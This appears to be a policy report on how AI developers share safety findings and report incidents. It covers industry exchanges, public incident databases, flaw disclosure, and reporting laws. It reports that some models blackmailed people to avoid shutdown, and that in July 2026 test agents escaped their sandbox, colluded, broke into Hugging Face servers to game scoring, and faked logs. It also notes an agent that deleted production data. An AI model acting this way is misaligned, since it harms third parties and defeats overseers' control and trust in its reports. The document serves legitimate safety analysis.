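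The Frontier Model Forum calls the results of the first year "promising" and reports that shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any of these improvements. That is a weak basis for judging the exchange. The Forum could strengthen it with little effort by describing one old jailbreak that all the members have since blocked.

The Forum has not disclosed how many items members have shared through the exchange, what format they used, or whether anyone checks an item before other companies act on it. It has not explained how it would detect or punish a forbidden use, and it has published no procedure for correcting, revoking or recalling an item. The text of the agreement does not seem to be public either.

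The Forum may well have sensible rules on all of this. With only six members, it may not need some of them, since an engineer at A who finds a mistake in a list can phone a colleague at each of the other five. Phone calls would work less well with 30 members, or if one of the five had already passed the list to a contractor.

The public could follow the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing, the US government's exchange, because an inspector general published the figures. The public would have no way of finding out if five of the Forum's six members stopped contributing.

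In February the Forum announced a plan to try out voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier model developers. In May it repeated that it was working on this and considering exchanges with governments. It does not seem to have announced any new participants since.

There has been little news about the exchange. As of June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's web page for it, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed only three updates: the original announcement, the February progress report and the May paper. Meserole's testimony followed in June, and the Forum seems to have published nothing further about how the exchange works.

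### The case for a small, closed exchange

A company that reports a jailbreak tells its competitors about a fault in its own product. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will do this only if they trust the recipients, and that the value of an exchange "erodes quickly" if they fear fines, lawsuits or a loss to competitors. A small group makes trust easier to build and reciprocity easier to enforce.

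Some of the information is also dangerous. A public collection of working jailbreaks would help anyone who wanted to misuse the models, and the experience of ClawHub, the open registry of agent skills, suggests that attackers would soon find it. The Frontier Model Forum wants to share some of the tools it has developed with a wider group, but considers them too sensitive to release publicly. The danger is a strong reason to keep secret how a model could help make a pathogen. It is a weaker reason to withhold a jailbreak that every developer has already blocked, although old jailbreaks may still work on open-weight models that nobody has updated.

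The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the range of topics narrow. It expects a vague mandate to flood some participants with information they can't use, while people who need a warning may not get it because nobody is responsible for sending it. Limiting the exchange to a few defined risks lets the Forum bring together the engineers who work on the repairs. Meserole likewise advised Congress to value meaningful information over volume and to build on existing channels, which he expects to be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The record of Automated Indicator Sharing supports the point about volume.

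Members also want to protect their intellectual property. A full account of a jailbreak may reveal how a company filters requests or what instructions it gives its model. The Forum reports that its legal and technical arrangements protect such secrets and comply with antitrust law, but it has not described those arrangements. The companies seem to disagree about the legal risk. Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sees no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

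### Objections from outside

Critics doubted the Forum's independence when it launched in 2023. The linguist Emily Bender described the companies' assurances as an attempt to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI, worried that governments had ceded leadership in AI to the private sector. Both spoke before the exchange existed, but nothing published about it since would resolve their concerns. The companies choose what to share, and their own organisation, the Forum, reports on their success.

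The Forum might reply that regulators have other ways of learning about dangers. Meserole pointed out that many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government. The Forum also told a government workshop in May that it plays no part in compulsory incident reporting. That division of work is reasonable as long as companies report serious events to the authorities as well as to each other.

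Meserole's testimony contains some evidence that information was not reaching policymakers. He argued that the hacking abilities of recent models should not have surprised anyone, because they followed a trend visible for nearly two years. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models reached around 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%. But Meserole acknowledged that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been low, although the six companies had been free to discuss such abilities with each other since March 2025. Much of the evidence was public, so secrecy can't be the only reason officials missed the trend, but the companies' private exchange did not solve the problem.

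Developers outside the Forum have objected to a similar arrangement, though no detailed criticism of their exclusion from this exchange seems to have appeared. In August 2026 the White House agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary framework for frontier models and kept the rules private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

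The objection also applies to the Forum, though with less force. Companies have a strong claim to read rules that a government may judge them by, but no obvious right to a competitor's private research. Still, small developers may need the warnings more than the members do. Suppose Microsoft finds a flaw in a family of open-weight models and tells the other five members. A start-up whose product runs on one of those models may have no security team, and may learn of the flaw only when a customer is harmed. The Forum's plan to admit other frontier developers would not help the start-up, which doesn't train frontier models.

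Members could partly answer this objection by publishing each flaw after repairing it, with enough detail for others to check their own systems. They could also publish yearly totals without revealing anything dangerous. Neither step would give outsiders the early warning that members get, and small developers would still need time to read the notices.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

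In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models instead of sharing records or weights. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. The models stayed on their owners' computers, and the testers sent prompts and received answers as a customer would. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

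A developer that receives a list of jailbreaks from a rival still has to try them on its own model, but if the rival tests that model directly, the results already apply to it.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's newest models. Both did well at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but they were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason before answering. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time and so made few mistakes. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

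It isn't obvious which behaviour is better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one model declines 70 questions out of 100, answers 25 correctly and gets 5 wrong. Another declines 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The second gives twice as many correct answers, which may suit someone who checks every fact. But 44% of its answers are wrong, compared with 17% for the first, so someone who doesn't check them would be safer with the first.

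Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini and two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for misaligned behaviour, such as helping a user do harm or acting against the people in charge of the model. The reasoning models, and o3 in particular, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests in simulated conversations, including making drugs and planning attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In artificial scenarios that gave them a strong motive and an easy opportunity, all the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a person to avoid being shut down.

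The results are more informative than anything the Forum has published about its exchange. They include the models' names, descriptions of the tests and findings that embarrassed each company. Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding fault with OpenAI's models, so its praise for o3 is especially credible.

Comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable, because Anthropic had developed its tests while working on Claude and knew Claude's behaviour much better than that of OpenAI's models. Claude may have looked better because Anthropic had already corrected faults that the tests detect, or worse because the tests targeted its known weaknesses. The exercise also covered only models already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so customers learned about faults in models that OpenAI was already replacing.

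Sharing access has its own risks. The model's owner can record every prompt the tester sends and learn the tester's private tests. It could then train its next model to pass them. The tester, in turn, receives thousands of answers from a rival's model, which it could use to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Two companies can control these risks with a contract, but six companies testing each other would need up to 15 contracts, one for each pair.

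A developer can withdraw access to its model more easily than it can take back weights or a list of jailbreaks. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. OpenAI still kept what it had learned from its tests.

### Plans for a Standards Authority

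Several companies moved towards closer cooperation in September 2026, as worries about advanced AI grew. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for limits on developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly supported it. Three days later, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was planning such a body with the other two companies. Lehane told journalists that the three had been talking for several weeks.

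Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety group tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

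The new body is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. According to Stan, it would write standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies have not disclosed what action it could take against a member that ignored the standards.

Without government oversight, the Standards Authority's resemblance to FINRA is limited. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, and the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA can therefore fine a firm or put it out of business. An AI company that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

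None of the published accounts mentions a commitment to share findings. The planned standard for incident reports comes closest, but the accounts don't specify who would receive the reports. If they went only to the Authority's staff, other developers would learn nothing from them. The standard could still help indirectly, because companies that define an incident the same way can compare their records. It is also unclear how the Authority would work with the Forum. Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, are not among the Authority's planners.

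Stan also reports criticism of industry self-regulation in general. Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also objected. As of early December 2026, the companies do not seem to have launched the Authority or named its head, though their own deadline has not yet passed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" means AI in this context, and is used because Trump prefers the term.

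*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do during training and use, and stop it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

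Under this arrangement, findings go to the company's own board. Published descriptions of the accord mention no requirement to share them with other developers or the public. If an auditor found that Google's controls had missed a dangerous ability, Google's board would learn of it, but Google would not have to tell Meta, whose controls might have the same gap. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' belief that each company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

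The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could discuss findings at these meetings, and a standard often begins with an account of what went wrong. But a company can support a new standard without revealing which of its own failures led it to do so.

The accord creates no legal duties. Its text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

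| | Forum exchange | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Sharing of findings | Allowed, apparently not required | No commitment reported | No commitment reported |
| Enforcement | Not published | Not disclosed | None announced |
| Position in early December 2026 | In operation | Planned | Signed |

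The accord includes xAI, which trains frontier models but is not a Forum member, but not Forum members Amazon and Microsoft. No account of the promised meetings seems to have appeared in the two months since the signing, so it is unclear whether xAI now learns more from the other developers than it did before.

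## Public databases of AI incidents and flaws

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange their findings confidentially. McGregor (2020) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the database was modelled on aviation. When an aircraft crashes, investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings, so every manufacturer can learn from them. AI has no comparable investigators, so the database collects what is already public, mostly news articles.

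McGregor's slides *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) give the number of reports in May 2026. Each report is one article or other document, and several can concern the same incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents at about the same time.

### From a news article to an entry

Anyone can submit a news article about an incident involving AI to the AI Incident Database through a web form, with the article's address, author, dates and full text. An editor then decides whether the incident belongs in the database. Version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The system must also have helped to cause the harm, which usually means that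 the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. For example, if a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist while an employee is steering it by remote control, the accident may not qualify.

Near harm means something outside the system prevented the damage. An incident counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This rule keeps the collection manageable but leaves out evidence about which safeguards work.

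If the cyclist sues a month later, an editor adds the article about the lawsuit to the same entry. If another robot of the same model hits someone else for a similar reason, the editor may record a "variant" of the first incident. Finding the right entry takes work, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to link new reports to existing incidents.

The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever was harmed. Here are some of the fields of a real entry, from the AI Incident Database's *Democratic integrity* page, with the description shortened:

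| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Incident ID | 968 |
| Title | "'Pravda' Network, Successor to 'Portal Kombat,' Allegedly Seeding AI Models with Kremlin Disinformation" |
| Incident date | 24 February 2022 |
| Description | A network said to be based in Moscow filled the internet with false stories. In an audit by NewsGuard, ten chatbots repeated them 33% of the time |
| Harmed parties | Include "Democratic integrity" |
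| Reports | 27 |

The word "allegedly" appears because the database records public allegations and does not investigate them. The incident's date reflects when the network began operating, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a count of chatbot incidents by year would place this one in a year when hardly anyone used chatbots.

Editors can explain such choices in a note. For example, the AI Incident Database (2026) includes a note on Incident 1655, about the music generator Suno, explaining that the date in a court document's file name is wrong.

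Some entries also have labels from classification schemes, one based on the harm the incident caused and another on the technical failure behind it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 of more than 750 incidents had labels from the first scheme and 188 from the second. Two years later, no scheme covered the whole database, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). MIT's AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to classify the database's reports.

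Labels for the technical causes of AI incidents are often educated guesses. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes how annotators look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, then infer a likely cause from these and their own expertise. They mark each label as "known" or "potential". Keeping that distinction is useful when searching by cause, because a wrong guess about an early incident can influence the labels on later ones.

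### Corrections, removals and old copies

Editors are supposed to correct mistakes openly and to leave a note if they change which event an entry covers. They may state a court's finding as fact, but if a company settles without admitting anything, they should still call the claims against it "alleged".

Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors should revise an entry when new reporting undermines it, and reclassify or remove it if nothing supports the involvement of AI any longer. This could happen if a newspaper reports that a recording of a politician is a deepfake and an expert later establishes that it is genuine. The editors decide, and there seems to be no formal appeal for a company that disputes an entry. However, the database's *Terms of use* let copyright owners demand the removal of text that infringes their rights, which could leave an accurate entry with less evidence.

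Anyone can download the complete database, but a downloaded copy doesn't change when an editor corrects the original. The website offers notifications of new incidents and other updates, but the guide doesn't describe a way to warn people who have an old copy. Removing an entry is therefore more like delisting it than revoking it. In the STIX format for cyber-threat data, by contrast, the record itself includes a "revoked" field.

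Database maintenance can also change the statistics. If editors discover that two names belong to the same company and merge them, the company's incident count rises even though no new incidents have occurred.

### The OECD's monitor and its questionnaire

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its material automatically. It receives groups of related articles from a news-tracking platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues compare the two collections:

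| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Groups of articles from a news platform |
| Who selects | Human editors | Language models |
| Later articles on an event | Added to the existing entry | May become a new entry after four days |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The monitor has about six times as many incidents as the database, but it may count the same event more than once. If the robot hits the cyclist on 1 June, the police open an investigation on 10 June and the cyclist sues in July, the monitor may count three incidents where the database has one. Its models also let through articles about general trends.

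The monitor publishes a reason for each label, which helps readers spot doubtful labels. The entry *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (OECD, 2025) concerns a legal letter about chatbots that imitated Disney characters. The stated reason for labelling it an incident is that the chatbots had violated copyright and reportedly behaved harmfully towards children. This describes the harm fairly, but the news was Disney's reaction to it. The AI Incident Database's editors would normally attach such a letter to an entry about the harm itself.

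Human selection also leaves gaps. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. One person's interests can therefore affect the statistics. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspect that the number partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

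The OECD has published a questionnaire, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, which groups were harmed, and whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The person reporting can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. If every country used the questionnaire, their records would be much easier to compare. But a journalist could answer few of the technical questions, so it depends on responses from people with inside knowledge.

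### Events that never reach the press

Neither collection can include an event that nobody makes public. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If pᵢ is the chance of getting through stage i, the chance of being included is

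P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

In a hypothetical example, a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral might have a 90% chance of passing each stage, which gives it a 53% chance of being included. An unfair credit score in a small country might have a 50% chance at each stage, which gives it only a 1.6% chance. A moderate disadvantage at each stage makes the second event about 34 times less likely to be included.

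*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases and acknowledges a similar bias. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a newspaper would report, so such harms are probably undercounted. None of the records contains a child's own account.

Large companies also attract more coverage. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and found a big technology company among the developers or deployers in 35% of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. A product with more users has more opportunities to cause harm, so this doesn't mean OpenAI's products are less safe than other companies'.

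Suppose one assistant has 40 recorded incidents and 400 million users, while another has 10 incidents and 20 million users. The second has a quarter as many incidents but five times as many per user. In the slides, McGregor makes the same point about self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road.

### Ambiguous cases and disagreements over labels

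Editors also struggle with events they know a lot about. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders could not tell exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm outlasted the accusations because some children had been taken into care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands. Tesla crashes raise a similar problem when an official investigation groups more than a dozen of them together without the details needed to tell them apart.

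An entry in an incident database can cover one person or a large group, so growth in the number of entries is a poor measure of how fast harm is growing. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one person, but the twelve from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few covered large groups, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

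Several studies have measured whether people assign the same labels to the same incident. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers classified five security incidents, and their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 on an index where higher values mean closer agreement. ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55. The researchers disagreed most about the type of harm, perhaps because two of them had much less experience than the third. Five incidents are too few to support a general conclusion.

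*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) tested labels for how companies and authorities had responded to incidents. It used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and C is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. If two people would agree on half the labels by chance and actually agree on 88%, kappa is 0.76. That was also the score for the study's two human annotators. A language model scored 0.84 with one of them and 0.88 with the other, so a model can now apply labels about as consistently as a person. For one rare type of response, rules against conflicts of interest, the two people scored only 0.17.

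High agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. If a newspaper names the wrong cause of an incident, two careful annotators and a language model will probably all copy the mistake.

### What a developer can do with an entry

Entries in the AI Incident Database are probably most useful for showing other developers what to test. *Report 7027*, for example, belongs to Incident 1424, in which the programming agent Claude Code reportedly deleted an organisation's production data. Another developer could give its own agent a harmless copy of a live system, assign it routine maintenance, and check whether it asks before deleting anything.

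Reproducing the original failure is much harder. The developer would need the exact version of the agent, the instructions it received, its permissions and the commands it ran. The database has a field for the product or model but no separate one for the version, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product may change greatly while keeping its name. The developer cannot test whether a repair would have prevented the accident unless one of the attached reports supplies these details.

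An official investigation can supply such details, but most AI incidents do not get one. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its author used investigators' reports and press coverage to identify 24 sources of risk, from the car's technology to the company's culture.

The database's team hoped companies would publish responses explaining what had gone wrong. By March 2025 editors had labelled 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of them didn't meet the database's definition. Many recorded what victims or politicians had said. The few genuine responses promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned.

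McGregor blames liability law. A frank account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but the victim's lawyers may be able to obtain it and use it at trial. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This should make each company's products safer, but competitors would learn nothing from it.

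### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

Software companies have an established procedure for handling flaws, even those that have harmed no one. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the flaw. A shared catalogue called CVE gives each known flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it.

In 2023 researchers discovered that ChatGPT, when told to repeat the word "poem" forever, sometimes output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The AI Incident Database would probably class such a demonstration as an "issue", its term for a hazard that has not yet caused a known incident.

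In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including McGregor, proposed a common system for such reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The form they designed asks for much of what a press-based entry leaves out:

| What a developer needs | Description of Incident 968 | Proposed flaw report |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Not given | Version of the system |
| Conditions | Not given | Time, session and context |
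| Behaviour | Chatbots repeated false stories | Description of the flaw and the policy it violates |
| Means of checking | Not given | Examples or material for reproducing the flaw |
| Progress | Not given | Status of the report |

Reproducing a flaw in a language model often takes many attempts, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a prompt defeats a safeguard 5% of the time. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing the problem, and might dismiss a correct report. A developer testing a repair can miss the flaw in the same way, so a good report should include how many times the prompt was tried and how many times the flaw appeared.

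The developer would receive the report first, but other companies' systems may have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore want a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone affected, including other developers and companies that build products on their models. The centre could reach the start-up that the Frontier Model Forum's exchange leaves out. It would also hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security and rules about who sees a report before a fix is ready.

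Researchers also need protection, because many companies' terms forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and someone who tests them could lose their account or be sued. Longpre and colleagues ask companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy. Attackers could pretend to be researchers, but the promise would not cover anyone who broke the rules. A harder problem is that the company would usually judge whether a researcher had followed the rules.

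People outside a company are likely to find problems that the company misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those people may have been employees or paying customers, so the figure doesn't measure what independent researchers would add.

Adoption has been partial. Some developers pay for reports of jailbreaks, usually within limits they set. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. H.R. 9333, the bill on common definitions, would also start with voluntary reporting, and McGregor expects a difficult political argument over its terms and thresholds. The bill does not seem to have become law.

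No coordination centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed seems to have opened. McGregor wrote in June that the infrastructure for collecting and distributing incident data on a large scale did not yet exist, and in July Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near misses. A researcher who discovers a flaw shared by five companies' models therefore still has to contact each company under its own rules.

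## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Few AI failures have such a detailed public record, and most of it exists because the two companies chose to publish what they knew. No law seems to have required OpenAI to tell other developers anything.

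### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who learned | What they learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its own observation |
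| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | Agents had overloaded an internal software server and gained too much access to it | Investigation of an outage |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | Someone's AI agents had broken in | Its own monitoring |
| 16 July | The public | The same, with the attacker still unknown | Hugging Face's website |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team | Its own agents were responsible | A security alert, then an investigation |
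| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | The same | Direct notice and a public statement |
| 29 July to 16 August | METR and Redwood Research | How the agents had reasoned and cooperated | Visits to OpenAI |
| 26 August | Other developers and the public | Causes and planned changes | Reports by OpenAI and METR |

The warning in late May did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage. OpenAI writes that they did not know about the message board or how much the agents were using it to cooperate. They had the server repaired, which happened to wipe the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

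Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. In its 16 July post, the company considered that the agents might have run on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

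OpenAI also sent several private notices. OpenAI (2026) reports that it told the maker of the server software about the flaws its agents had found, and that it was notifying other online services where agents had used exposed passwords or keys. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI warned other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, although the Forum's agreement probably covered the break-in.

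The explanation for the break-in changed during the investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a main cause, but added that many agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they thought the answer alone would not earn a pass. A developer who knew only the July version might protect its answer key better but do nothing about agents that keep attacking once they have the answer. OpenAI added dated updates to its July statement, but the original explanation is still there.

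### METR's six days at OpenAI

Three researchers wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than 70,000 messages and files posted on the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They estimate that 1,200 agents used the board when they should have worked separately, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

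The three researchers could not read all of that in the time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, an agent under investigation had faked part of the record of what it had done. The fakes were small, but they make the logs less trustworthy, and investigators normally treat logs as the best evidence available.

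OpenAI set the terms of METR's review, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out the warning in late May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes it.

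METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The researchers stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes the report easier to trust. But investigators who depend on companies to invite them back are in a weak position to criticise those companies.

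Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. METR itself had asked for more in July. The Decoder reports that it wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. The investigators could also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take months, and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

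### The rules in California, the EU and New York

Three sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this reporting from developers sharing findings with one another. The table is based on Counsel Stack's copy of California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill containing New York's RAISE Act. Its EU entries are based on The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and a summary by the law firm BCLP.

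| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury through loss of control or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | A serious incident, such as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same as California |
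| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the type | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened |
| If lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate rule in the summaries used here | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
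| Onward sharing | Other parts of government; anonymised yearly report from 2027 | No routine duty to share lessons with other developers | Other parts of government; anonymised yearly report from 2028 |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that fails to report under the RAISE Act can be penalized up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation, according to IRMI. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

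None of the three gives other developers a right to see a report. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and the yearly summaries must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's security. A rival may learn from a summary that four incidents happened last year, but not what to test for. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

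OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and published its statement the next day, before any of the three reporting deadlines. Counting from 20 July, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July, the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches by 25 July, and California's rule by 4 August. A report in late May would have been much more useful, because it would have come six weeks before the break-in. But the agents do not seem to have harmed anyone by then, so probably none of the three rules would have applied.

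### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law does not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

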